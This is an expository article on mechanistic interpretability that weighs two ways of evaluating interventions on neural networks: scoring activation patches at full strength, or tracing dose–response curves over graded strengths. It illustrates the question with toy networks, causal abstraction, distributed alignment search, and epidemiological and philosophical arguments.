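# Judging causal interventions on neural networks by the path of intermediate states or by the endpoint

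## What it means to turn an intervention up gradually

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their answers. Reading a network's internal numbers can show what information they carry, but not whether the network uses it. To test that, researchers intervene by changing some of the numbers while the network runs and watching the output. In most studies, they make the change at a single strength, usually full strength, and judge their explanation by that one result. In others, they raise the strength in small steps and treat the whole sequence of results as evidence about how the network works. Researchers disagree about how much the sequence adds, and some suspect that it mostly reflects the path the experimenter chose.

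### From a prompt to a logit difference

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits a prompt such as "The Colosseum is in the city of" into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then refines these vectors. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool for running intervention experiments without programming, defines an activation as the vector at a given layer and token position.

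*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a running sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. Each layer reads from this sum and adds its output to it rather than overwriting it. If an experimenter changes the residual stream at layer 5, the change therefore stays in the sum and can affect every later layer, unless one of those layers cancels it.

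After the last layer, an "unembedding" step converts the final vector into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. To get probabilities, the model raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. For the Colosseum prompt, "Rome" should have the highest probability.

Researchers need a readout, a number that summarises the output. It could be the probability of "Rome" or the logit difference, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". A logit difference of 5 means that the model gives Rome *e*⁵, or about 148, times the probability of Paris. When readouts disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference most, because components of a transformer add to logits in a roughly linear way while probabilities respond exponentially. If Rome and Paris are the only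 possible answers, moving the logit difference from −6 to −4 raises the probability of Rome by less than two percentage points, while moving it from −1 to 1 raises that probability by 46. As an intervention is turned up steadily, the logit difference can therefore rise in a straight line while the probability rises suddenly.

### Patching and steering

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure with a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and a corrupted prompt that changes only the landmark, "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the corrupted prompt and records the output. A third run uses the corrupted prompt but replaces one activation with its saved value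 from the clean run. If the model now answers "Paris", the copied activation carried information that determines which city the model names. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, copying the layer-20 activation at the token "Tower" into the run on the Colosseum prompt flips the prediction from "Rome" to "Paris".

Zhang and Nanda normalize the patched run's logit difference by subtracting the corrupted run's logit difference and dividing by the gap between the clean and corrupted values. The score is 0 if the patch leaves the logit difference at its corrupted value and 1 if it restores the clean value. For example, if the Paris-minus-Rome difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the patch scores 6/8, or 0.75.

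Inserting activations from the clean run into the corrupted run is called denoising, and it tests which activations suffice to restore a behaviour. In noising, the experimenter inserts an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run and sees whether the behaviour breaks, which tests whether the activation was necessary. The two often don't mirror each other, and *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that they estimate different causal quantities.

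Steering starts from a different wish, which is usually to change how the model behaves. The simplest version adds a multiple of a fixed vector to an activation:

h → h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is the steering vector and α is the intervention strength. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, compute v by the common "difference of means" method. To steer towards safe handling of code, for example, they subtract the average activation on a set of malicious prompts from the average on a set of safe prompts. The formula does not fix α, so the experimenter can choose 1, 8 or a negative number. In the simplified transformer they analyse, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak as α grows and then falls.

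### Raising the strength in steps

A patch can also come in degrees. Write h₀ for the activation that the run would have computed anyway and h₁ for the one copied from the other run. A partial patch inserts

(1−α)h₀ + αh₁

At α = 0 nothing changes, at α = 0.25 the network receives a vector a quarter of the way along the straight line from h₀ to h₁, and at α = 1 the replacement is complete. The same expression can be rewritten as h₀ + α(h₁ − h₀), which is steering with v = h₁ − h₀. In practice, patching computes a new direction for each pair of prompts, whereas steering applies one fixed direction to every prompt.

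Studies differ in how finely they divide the line. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, a study of how models recover from damaged inputs, Garg and Beck (2026) move an activation from its clean value towards its corrupted value at strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They compare each change in the output with the change predicted by a straight-line extrapolation from the clean state. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) use 50 evenly spaced strengths in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*.

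*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a steering path as a function that assigns an activation to every number α between 0 and 1. The activations inserted one by one form the activation path, and the resulting outputs form the output trajectory, a path through the space of possible outputs. Plotting one readout from the trajectory against α gives a dose–response curve, a pharmacology term for the effect of a drug at rising doses. The endpoint is the result at the final or chosen strength, which is α = 1 for a full patch and, for steering, whatever value the experimenter chose. The activation path need not be straight, and Wurgaft and colleagues prefer curved paths that stay close to activations the model produces on its own.

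In the Eiffel Tower example, h₀ and h₁ are both natural activations, meaning that the network computed them while running on ordinary inputs. The vectors between them come from interpolation, and the network may never produce anything like the halfway point on any text. Much of the disagreement over paths stems from this difference.

The phrase "intermediate states" is confusing because it has two meanings. The results of an experiment that inserts activations at layer 2 can be arranged in a table, with one row for each strength and one column for each layer from layer 2 onwards. The layer-2 column contains the activations that the experimenter chose and inserted, which are intermediate between no change and full change. The rest of each row contains the downstream states, which are the activations that the network computed in later layers at that strength. These are intermediate between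 the intervention and the output.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, fill in most of such a table. They work with the seven days of the week, whose average activations in the model Llama-3.1-8B lie roughly on a circle in calendar order. They fit a smooth ring through the seven points, move an activation around it in equal steps at layer 2, and measure both the output and the residual stream at layers 3 to 31. The output changes slowly while the inserted activation is near one of the seven points and quickly while it is between two. In the residual stream, this unevenness grows from layer to layer, so it does not arise only at the final conversion into probabilities. The response is smoother when they intervene at layer 28, close to the output. "The intermediate states were smooth" could refer to the ring, the later layers or the answers, and in this experiment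 it would be true only of the ring.

The experimenter tests each strength on the path in a separate forward pass (one run of the network from input to output). They insert the activation for α = 0.25, let the later layers finish and record the output, then start again from the same prompt with α = 0.5. Nothing carries over between runs, so testing the strengths in reverse or random order would give identical numbers. The output trajectory is a response curve that the experimenter assembles by ordering these runs by α, and it doesn't show the network moving from one state to the next.

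General causal theory makes the same distinction for systems that do evolve in time. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) models a "soft" intervention as a force that pulls a variable towards a target, and defines its effect as the state in which the system finally settles. Repeating this with stronger and stronger forces shows how that final state depends on strength. The paper separately defines interventions that hold a variable for a while and then release it, because timing matters there. A language model that writes more than one token also goes through a process in time. It appends each new token to the text and runs again, so earlier tokens influence later ones. But that process takes place within one text at one strength, so turning up α does not trace it.

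### Three small networks

A toy example shows what we can and cannot learn from a response curve. Suppose the activation is a single number z, which the experimenter raises from 0 to 1. Network A outputs z. Network B outputs 1 if z is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Network C has two internal units, one computing z² and the other z(1−z), and outputs their sum.

| z | Output of A | Output of B | C's unit z² | C's unit z(1−z) | Output of C |
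|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An experimenter who compares only z = 0 with z = 1 cannot tell A from B, because both go from 0 to 1. Another run at z = 0.25 separates them, since A gives 0.25 and B still gives 0.

Real networks produce curves of both shapes. Janiak and colleagues blended activations from pairs of prompts after the first layer of a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, and measured how far the output had moved as a share of the total distance, so that every curve starts at 0 and ends at 1 by construction. For similar prompts, such as two sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was nearly straight, as in network A. For dissimilar ones, such as "The house at the end of the street was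 very" and the same words ending in "in", the curve stayed flat, jumped and went flat again, much as in network B. (The comparison is loose, since here one network gives both shapes on different prompts.)

Hidden thresholds are also a concern in ordinary experiments. *ScopeSAE* (2026) first reports an intervention at two all-or-nothing settings, then adds a sweep over 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 to check that the effect was not an artefact of those two settings. The model's prediction error changed steadily in one direction along each axis of the sweep. This suggests that the direction of the effect is consistent, but with only five points per axis, the error could still change fairly abruptly between neighbouring points.

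Network C shows the opposite problem, that two networks can have identical curves but different mechanisms. Since z² + z(1−z) = z, C's output equals A's at every strength, so adding more steps will not reveal a difference. Yet C reaches its answer through two units, while A uses none. Garg and Beck make the same point about real models, noting that matching outputs do not show whether a model preserved its computation.

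To tell C from A, an experimenter has to look at the downstream states or intervene on them, and the strength at which they do so matters. C's second unit outputs 0 at both endpoints, so an experimenter who records the units only at z = 0 and z = 1 would conclude that it does nothing. Deleting the unit doesn't change the output at either endpoint, but at z = 0.5 it cuts the output from 0.5 to 0.25.

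A sceptic can reply that all this depends on whether ordinary inputs ever give z a value between 0 and 1. If they only set z to 0 or 1, then A, B and C behave identically in use, C's second unit is idle, and the differences in the middle rows of the table describe how the networks react to inputs that an experimenter made up. If ordinary inputs produce values in between, those rows describe the networks' normal behaviour. We can't tell from the outputs alone which is the case.

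One position is that the endpoint is the proper test, because a full patch specifically tests whether an activation carries the deciding information. Heimersheim and Nanda expect a nearly yes-or-no answer when a patching experiment is meant to confirm a hypothesis. A second position, which Wurgaft and colleagues defend for paths that follow the model's natural activations, is that the trajectory is itself evidence about how the network organises what it represents. A third is that the trajectory mostly reflects the route the experimenter chose. Gupta and colleagues strengthen this suspicion by pointing out that interpolation, not any observed activation, determines where a fitted curve runs between its data points.

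## The case for judging by the endpoint

An explanation of a network usually names something the network keeps track of. Suppose a researcher thinks that a language model reading "The keys on the table" stores whether the subject is singular or plural and uses this to choose between "is" and "are". This variable has two possible values, and a full-strength patch replaces one with the other. If the verb changes as expected, the hypothesis has passed its test. The main reason for judging by the endpoint is that the hypothesis doesn't cover the states between those two values.

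### Making the same swap in the network and the algorithm

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) makes this reasoning precise by defining when a simple algorithm counts as a faithful simplification of a network. It treats both as causal models, with variables that a researcher can set. The researcher proposes an alignment between them, for instance that the activation at the last token in layer 8 holds the algorithm's variable NUMBER, and then makes the same swap in the network and the algorithm.

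An interchange intervention uses a base input, such as "The key on the table", and a source input, such as "The keys on the table". In the algorithm, the researcher runs the base input but gives the variable NUMBER the value it has on the source, so the output is "are". In the network, the swap is ordinary activation patching from the source run into the base run. Running the algorithm as well gives a definite prediction for every pair of inputs, and the algorithm is a faithful description of the network only if the network's answers match those predictions.

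The theory also assigns each activation the value that the algorithm's variable has on the input that produces it. An activation that no input produces has no value. A half-and-half blend of a singular and a plural activation will normally have no value, so the algorithm makes no prediction for it. The network will still output some verb, but neither "is" nor "are" would count for or against the hypothesis.

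The argument is weaker for quantities. If the hypothesis is that the network stores a temperature, a blend of the activations for 10 and 20 degrees might well represent 15, and a researcher could then test the algorithm's prediction for 15. But the researcher could instead copy the activation from a prompt that mentions 15 degrees, which avoids assuming that the average of two activations represents the average of two temperatures.

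### What the endpoint scores measure

Researchers usually score a full patch with the normalized measure from the Eiffel Tower example. As a formula, with each term standing for the logit difference in that run, it is

patching score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

The denominator is the change in output when the whole input changes, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call the total effect. The numerator is the indirect effect, the change in output when only the chosen component takes its new value. The score is therefore the share of the total effect that the patch reproduces, although this share can depend on the state of the rest of the network.

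Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) compares answers instead of logits:

IIA = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[network's answer after swap i = algorithm's answer after swap i]

Here N is the number of swaps, and the bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that a score of 1 for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network as in the algorithm.

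Suppose a researcher copies a plural activation into four singular prompts. In each case, the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" is −3 on the singular prompt and 3 on the plural one. After patching, the four differences are 2.4, 1.2, 0.6 and −0.6. The patching scores are therefore 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, with a mean of 0.65. The algorithm predicts "are" every time, and the network outputs "are" in the three runs with a positive difference, so IIA is 0.75. If the first three patches had restored the full difference of 3, the mean patching score would have been 0.85, but IIA would still have been 0.75.

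Both scores mean the same thing at any layer and in any model, so they are easy to compare across layers and models. They also take little compute. Patching every position of a 15-token prompt in a 32-layer model takes 480 runs per pair of prompts, and repeating this at 50 strengths would take 24,000. In a sweep, the researcher must also choose how many steps to take, what route to follow and how to summarise the curve, perhaps by its area, its steepest slope or the strength at which the answer flips. Each choice is another chance to find a pattern by luck. Judging by the endpoint removes these choices, though others remain, including the prompts and the readout.

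Some path methods can also give the result at the endpoint. Integrated gradients, a form of path attribution, adds up gradients along a straight line between two activations and divides the change in output among the numbers in the vector. These shares must sum to the difference in output between the two endpoints. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that one could therefore use the method to compute the result of a swap, though inefficiently.

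### Learning which part of an activation to swap

A whole activation contains more than the variable being studied, so researchers prefer to swap only the part that holds that variable. Earlier methods looked for that part among groups of neurons, which are the individual entries of the activation vector. This fails when a network spreads a variable over many entries.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden units hold the input pair rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if their sum is above 1.8. Suppose our hypothesis is that the network implements an algorithm that stores the two inputs separately. On the input (0, 1) the units hold −0.34 and 0.94, and on (1, 1) they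 hold 0.60 and 1.28. If we copy the first unit from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the network outputs "false". The algorithm would output "true" after the same swap, so the hypothesis seems to fail. But if we undo the rotation, swap the first coordinate and rotate again, the units hold 0.60 and 1.28 and the network outputs "true". The hypothesis was right, but each input is stored across both units rather than in a single one.

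Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method they introduce, finds such a rotation by training. The researcher freezes the network, picks a layer and a number of dimensions, and makes many swaps in the rotated coordinates. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation so that the network's answers after the swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) adds a version that also learns how many dimensions to swap, and applies it to the language model Alpaca. Because DAS joins part of one run's activation to part of another's, even its endpoint can be a vector that no input produces.

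The two-input network also shows why a supporter of endpoints might distrust a curve. If we hold the second input at 1 and raise the unrotated first coordinate from 0 to 1 in small steps, the answer flips at about 0.94. If we lower the network's threshold from 1.8 to 1.5, it still gets all four inputs right and passes every swap, but the answer flips at about 0.70. That difference would matter to someone who wants to know how close the network is to making a mistake, though it has no bearing on which algorithm the network runs, since both versions compute "and" from the same two stored inputs.

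Endpoint swaps can distinguish between algorithms that ordinary testing cannot. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a small network to compare two pairs of objects and answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Several algorithms solve this task perfectly. In a network with 16 units per layer, DAS at the first layer reached an accuracy of 1.00 for an algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the results. For one that only stores the first object and leaves the rest to the last step, it reached 0.52, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing. The best alignment with groups of neurons in a brute-force search scored 0.60 for the pair-checking algorithm. (The DAS figures are the best of three runs, on the same swaps that the researchers used to train the rotation.)

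A perfect score can still be ambiguous. In the language model BERT, the same team found a set of dimensions that seemed to store whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", and swapping it matched the algorithm every time. A further search split those dimensions into two parts that stored the identities of the two words, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. The network was therefore storing the two words rather than the relation between them. The team discovered this with more full-strength swaps, so resolving the ambiguity did not require a sweep.

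### Steering has no natural full strength

A patch is complete at α = 1, but a steering vector can always be made longer, so a study that reports a single steering score must choose a strength. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares steering methods on 500 concepts, runs each method at 14 strengths. A language model rates each response from 0 to 2 for how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low. For each method and concept, the benchmark selects the strength that scores best on five instructions and reports that strength's score on five others. The published score therefore reflects only the selected strength, which can differ between concepts. Using separate instructions for the final score reduces the benefit of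 choosing a strength that did well by chance, though five instructions is a small sample.

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) make their main comparison across a range of intervention strengths. They measure success as the share of outputs that mention a target such as "yoga" after they strengthen the matching feature. The same strength setting, α, can produce a small edit in one method and a large one in another, so they plot success against the relative size of the edit, ‖x′ − x‖/‖x‖, where x is the original activation and x′ the edited one. They also plot the coherence of the text against success. When they quote single success rates, they require coherence to stay within one point of the unsteered average. Under that limit, Logit Lens and Tuned Lens, two methods that edit activations through the model's token scores, succeed about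 50% and 60% of the time.

Judging by the endpoint therefore spares researchers a choice in patching but not in steering, where a good single number already depends on a sweep. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues see a deeper difference between the two methods, because an explanation confirmed by interchange interventions also lets the researcher control the network, but controlling a network does not show how it reasons. A steering vector might change behaviour by moving an activation that is identical on every input. Swapping that activation between real runs would change nothing, because the network never uses it to tell inputs apart.

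### A swap after a failed steering test

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tried both kinds of intervention on Qwen3.5-4B. They studied its chain-of-thought reasoning, the text a model writes before it answers, on puzzles with several candidate answers. They had trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a candidate from an activation, and wanted to know whether the information it used also controls what the model does.

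They first steered layer-20 activations in the direction that most increased the probe's preference for a chosen candidate. Each push was 0.4 times the length of the activation, a ratio they had fixed on separate data. As a control check, they steered at the point where the model writes its answer, and the answer changed in none of 400 items. The intervention was active, since at other positions it changed the next token in 20 of 400 items. The researchers declared the test uninterpretable.

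Then, just before the model mentioned candidate B, they replaced the layer-20 activation with one from elsewhere in the same text.

| Source of the new activation | Next mention is C | Next mention is B |
|---|---|---|
| No swap | 0.000 | 0.998 |
| Just before a mention of C | 0.700 | 0.277 |
| A random position | 0.086 | 0.524 |
| Just before another mention of B | 0.006 | 0.982 |
| Original plus noise of matched size | 0.003 | 0.990 |

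The random donor often disrupted the mention of B but seldom produced C, so damage alone does not explain the effect of the C donor. The researchers did not have to choose a steering strength for any of these comparisons.

The result is less impressive than the gap between 0.700 and 0.086 suggests. Han and colleagues consider the success close to expected, because an activation just before a mention has to carry what the later layers need to write that mention. They planned the swap only after the steering test had failed, label it exploratory and say that the two tests cannot be compared. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of swapped items, compared with 0.3% of untouched ones. The study is an example of a swap that gave a readable result where one steering strength gave none. It gives no reason to avoid sweeps in steering, since the steering may have been too weak and trying more strengths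 is an obvious way to find out.

### When the alignment is too flexible

DAS rotates activations into the coordinates where the swap takes place, but causal abstraction allows any invertible transformation, or "alignment map". *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task can be perfectly aligned with any network that solves it. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are, and that the network's layers have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. No layer may lose information about the input, and at every layer each possible output must have an activation that would produce it.

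Roughly, a flexible enough map can work as a lookup table. If every activation identifies the input it came from, the map can send each swapped combination to whichever activation makes the network output the algorithm's answer. The interchange accuracy is then perfect, but the match comes from the map.

This also happens in practice. The team tested Pythia language models on sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". With a non-linear map, their proposed algorithm reached 100% accuracy even on untrained models with random weights. With linear maps, it came close to 100% only once a model was fully trained.

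The usual reply is that researchers must restrict the map. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores the variable linearly, but they know of no principled way to trade accuracy against complexity when there isn't. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for restricting maps to linear ones, since it reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. But linearity may not be strict enough. *Parasite Features* (2026) finds that some linear maps imitate the hypothesized variable by linking causally unrelated features. It also finds that maps limited to rotations miss real structure in harder tasks.

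Another safeguard is to test the map on new material. When the training and test sentences shared no names, the flexible map of Sutter and colleagues scored poorly, as expected if it had memorised its examples. This test requires only full-strength swaps. Sweeping through a range of strengths in the same coordinates would rely on the same map, so the map would still need to be restricted. Patching a whole activation avoids the problem because it requires no trained map, but it tests only whether the activation as a whole carries the deciding information.

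## The case for judging by the whole dose–response curve

Many things that a network might represent come in degrees, such as a temperature or the strength of a preference. A hypothesis about one of these, unlike a hypothesis about "is" and "are", predicts the effects of patches of intermediate strength. An endpoint test leaves most of those predictions unchecked. The argument for checking them comes largely from epidemiology and the philosophy of biology.

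### The biological gradient

In his 1965 lecture *The Environment and Disease*, the statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed nine considerations for judging whether something in the environment causes a disease or merely accompanies it. The fifth is the "biological gradient", or dose–response curve. Among doctors who did not smoke, 0.07 per 1,000 died of lung cancer each year. The rate was 0.57 for those who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 for 15 to 24, and 2.27 for 25 or more. Hill thought this steady rise "adds a very great deal" to the plain comparison of smokers with non-smokers. If light smokers had died more often than heavy smokers, the causal explanation would have had to be more complicated, so the comparison would have been weaker evidence, though not necessarily worthless.

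Hill wrote that none of his nine considerations, including the gradient, could be a "sine qua non". Later evidence supports this caution. *Applying the Bradford Hill criteria in the 21st century*, a review of causal inference in molecular epidemiology, reports that most dose–response curves are non-linear and that their shape can vary between studies.

Hill could only observe smokers, so some other feature of their lives might have caused the cancers. The gradient made this less likely, since that feature would also have had to increase with the number of cigarettes. In a patching experiment, the researcher sets the activation directly, so a change in output at full strength already shows that the patch had an effect. It doesn't show which part of the patched vector mattered or what that part represents. Raising α scales every part of the vector together, so a smooth curve does not single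 out the part that the hypothesis is about. The curve is useful in a network instead because it can test a more detailed prediction.

### What a curve puts at risk

Höfler (2005), in *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality*, treats the difference between any two exposure levels as a separate causal effect. A theory that covers k levels therefore has to predict k−1 differences. They can follow any pattern, including one that is nonlinear or doesn't always rise, as long as the theory predicts it. If the observed differences match the prediction, they support the theory. If they don't match, either the theory is wrong or the researcher has failed to correct for some bias. An endpoint test compares only two levels (k = 2), so the theory has to predict only one difference.

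Measuring the output at intermediate levels of α can help distinguish hypotheses that predict the same endpoint. Suppose the output is 0 at α = 0 and 1 at α = 1. Under the first hypothesis, the output rises in a straight line, so it should be 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 at the three quarter points, give or take 0.1. Under the second, the output rises somehow, with every rising set of three values equally likely. The probability that all three values fall within the predicted ranges under the second hypothesis is 3! × 0.2³, or 0.048. A match at all three points therefore favours the straight line by about 21 to 1, compared with about 3 to 1 for a match at the midpoint alone.

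By the same calculation, a third hypothesis that predicts only a rise would gain no support over the rival from the curve, because every curve the rival allows also rises. More steps help only where the competing hypotheses predict different results, and only if the researcher states the prediction before seeing the curve. A researcher who sees the curve first can easily find an explanation for whatever shape appears.

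Testing more levels also adds chances for error, and Höfler warns that one mistaken conclusion among the k−1 comparisons can be enough to reject a correct theory. In a network, the most likely source of such a mistake is the assumption that a blend of two activations represents a blend of their values. This assumption can be wrong even if the hypothesis about what the network stores is right.

### Dials and switches

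The philosopher James Woodward's idea of causal specificity gives another reason to try many settings. *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology* (Weber, 2017) quotes his definition. Roughly, a cause is specific if many of its states each lead to one particular state of the effect, not too many of them lead to the same state, and most states of the effect can be reached this way. A cause is more specific the more states match up.

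Woodward's example is a radio, which Bourrat (2019), in *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction*, works through with a two-position power switch and a dial for eight stations. Both affect what we hear, but only the dial selects the station. Philosophers have measured this difference as the information that a randomly chosen setting gives about the result. With the radio on, the dial gives log₂ 8, or 3 bits, while the switch can never give more than 1. (If the radio is off half the time, the dial's average falls to 1.5 bits, which is still more than the switch gives.)

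Comparing no patch with one full patch tests only two values of an activation, so it cannot show whether the output changes gradually as the activation changes. A researcher could test this by raising α in steps or, as in the temperature example, by making full-strength swaps from prompts with different values. Woodward's idea therefore supports testing many values of a variable, but not necessarily using partial patches.

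Weber objects that the definition admits too many causes. Cells build proteins by reading a sequence from messenger RNA, with the help of adaptor molecules called transfer RNA. An experimenter who altered the adaptors could in principle produce any sequence of amino acids from the same messenger RNA, so the adaptors would also count as highly specific causes. Weber therefore considers only interventions that natural processes could also bring about and that the organism would survive. Steering raises a similar problem, since a large enough α may move the activation to values that the network never reaches on ordinary text.

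Bourrat stresses that Woodward also uses "specificity" in a second sense, in which a cause is specific if it has only one effect. Smoking is unspecific in this sense because it leads to many diseases. To check whether an intervention on a network is specific in this second sense, researchers have to measure more than the behaviour they hoped to change.

### A checklist for graded responses

*Criterion E2 — Graded Response* combines several of these ideas in a rule for intervention studies. It belongs to the Mechanistic Validity framework, a set of standards for claims about mechanisms inside neural networks. The rule requires researchers to test at least seven intervention strengths, for example between 0 and 20, and a study that tests only one or two fails. The effect must be negligible below some threshold, then grow monotonically with intervention strength until it levels off. At every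 strength, researchers must measure performance on both the target task and other tasks.

Several strengths are required because one or two cannot reveal the shape of the curve, though there is no argument for choosing seven. Seven evenly spaced values from 0 to 20 are 3.3 apart, so they locate a threshold only roughly. Under the criterion, a real mechanism should produce monotonic growth, and random noise should not produce a threshold, which is disputed. The argument for the plateau is more detailed. A curve that only rises could come from general damage to the network or from an effect on a particular computation. General damage will keep getting worse as the intervention gets stronger, while an effect on a particular computation should stop growing once that computation is saturated.

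Off-task measures help separate a specific effect from general damage, because general damage should affect unrelated tasks as well. The criterion is confusingly worded, since off-task performance is supposed to degrade both "beyond the plateau" and "before on-task metrics plateau". The clearest sign of a specific effect would be a target behaviour that levels off while other abilities are still intact.

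Hill's smoking figures would do badly on this checklist because they cover four levels and show no visible threshold or plateau. The criterion's reporting rule lets researchers report that they found neither, if they explain why, but it makes no such exception for monotonic growth. Two simple mechanisms show why it should. One is all-or-none, like network B in the earlier example, and the other has output 4α(1−α), which peaks at α = 1/2.

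| Strength α | All-or-none mechanism | Mechanism tuned to the middle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/6 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 5/6 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

An all-or-none output never falls as the intervention gets stronger, so it is monotonic if the word means only "never decreasing". It fails a stricter definition that requires the effect to increase steadily over some range of strengths. A network that chooses between "is" and "are" might well behave like this.

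The tuned mechanism fails the monotonicity rule on any reading. Suppose a model describes a room as comfortable if the temperature is near 20 degrees, and a researcher moves the stored temperature from 10 to 30. The endpoint test shows no effect, because the room is uncomfortable at both ends. A sweep through the values in between shows a large effect, but it rises and then falls, so the rule would count it as a failure. Höfler's version of the gradient handles both mechanisms better, because it compares the curve with the shape that the hypothesis predicts. A peak at 20 degrees would then support a hypothesis that predicted one.

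### Gradual changes to images

Responses that rise and fall also occur in real models. In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler gradually change the input image rather than an internal activation. In one experiment, they photographed a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus as each turned on a turntable, and gave the pictures to CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description. The average score for the correct animal was highest when the toy stood sideways and lowest when it faced towards or away from the camera. Comparing only the front and back views would miss most of this effect.

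To summarise a whole curve in one number, Penzel and Denzler use the expected property gradient magnitude. If X is the set of evenly spaced values of a property, such as fur colour, and F(Iₓ) is the model's output for the image with value x, then

E[|∇F|] = (1/|X|) Σₓ |∇ₓF(Iₓ)|

The score is the average steepness of the dose–response curve, ignoring whether it goes up or down. Noise can also make a curve steep, so the pairing of property values and outputs is shuffled 10,000 times to test whether the original score could be due to chance.

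The score can detect effects that an endpoint test misses, but it discards most of the curve's shape. If we measure steepness by the change from each step to the next, the changes along a curve that never falls add up to the difference between its ends. The average then depends only on that difference and the number of steps. Over the seven strengths in the table, the all-or-none mechanism scores 1/6, and so does a straight line from 0 to 1. The tuned mechanism scores 1/3, even though its ends are equal. (Penzel and Denzler estimate the slopes with a more elaborate formula, so for their scores this holds only approximately.)

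They tested the score on classifiers that tell cats from dogs. They trained one on ordinary data, one on only dark cats and light dogs, and one on the reverse, then used an image-editing model to gradually darken a light-furred dog. The two biased classifiers changed their answers and the unbiased one did not, yet their scores were close, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased classifiers and 0.0099 for the unbiased one. Changing the background's brightness gave scores of at most 0.0006. The difference between classifiers was clearer across all test images of dark-furred cats, where the biased ones averaged 0.0047 and 0.0031 and the unbiased one averaged 0.0015.

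Penzel and Denzler also used the score to predict whether an edit to fur colour would change a classifier's answer. The predictions were right 84% and 82% of the time for the two biased classifiers, compared with 68% and 67% for the best of six methods that highlight important image regions. This is good evidence for intervening on a property instead of highlighting regions, but it doesn't show that a curve is better than an endpoint, because running the fully edited image through the classifier usually shows whether the answer changed.

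### Editing a graded variable inside a model

Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, worked with activations and a continuous variable. English speakers can say "I gave her a book" or "I gave a book to her", and verbs differ in how strongly they favour one form. For 22 verbs, the researchers measured this verb bias in Llama-2-13B as the average share of probability the model gives to the "to" form, from 0 to 1.

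They then used priming, the tendency to repeat a sentence form that has just occurred. They ran the model on groups of sentences that shared a verb and a form, and saved the activation at the last verb. Averaging these activations over ten groups gave a steering vector. They made 50 vectors for each verb and form, 2,200 in all. When they added these vectors as the model processed new sentences with other verbs, the model shifted towards the form in the original sentences, reliably from layer 15 onwards.

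To find verb bias in the vectors, they reduced each one to the 50 directions along which the vectors varied most and fitted a regression that predicts the bias. They could then move a vector along the direction the regression had found. If the regression gives a vector the value η and the researcher wants η*, an edit of strength α produces

η + α(η* − η)

At α = 1 the vector reaches the target exactly. A half-strength edit has the same effect as a full-strength edit towards the value halfway between the starting point and the target on the regression's scale. Each strength therefore corresponds to a definite amount of verb bias, at least as measured by the regression. Zhou and colleagues kept α at 1 and varied the target.

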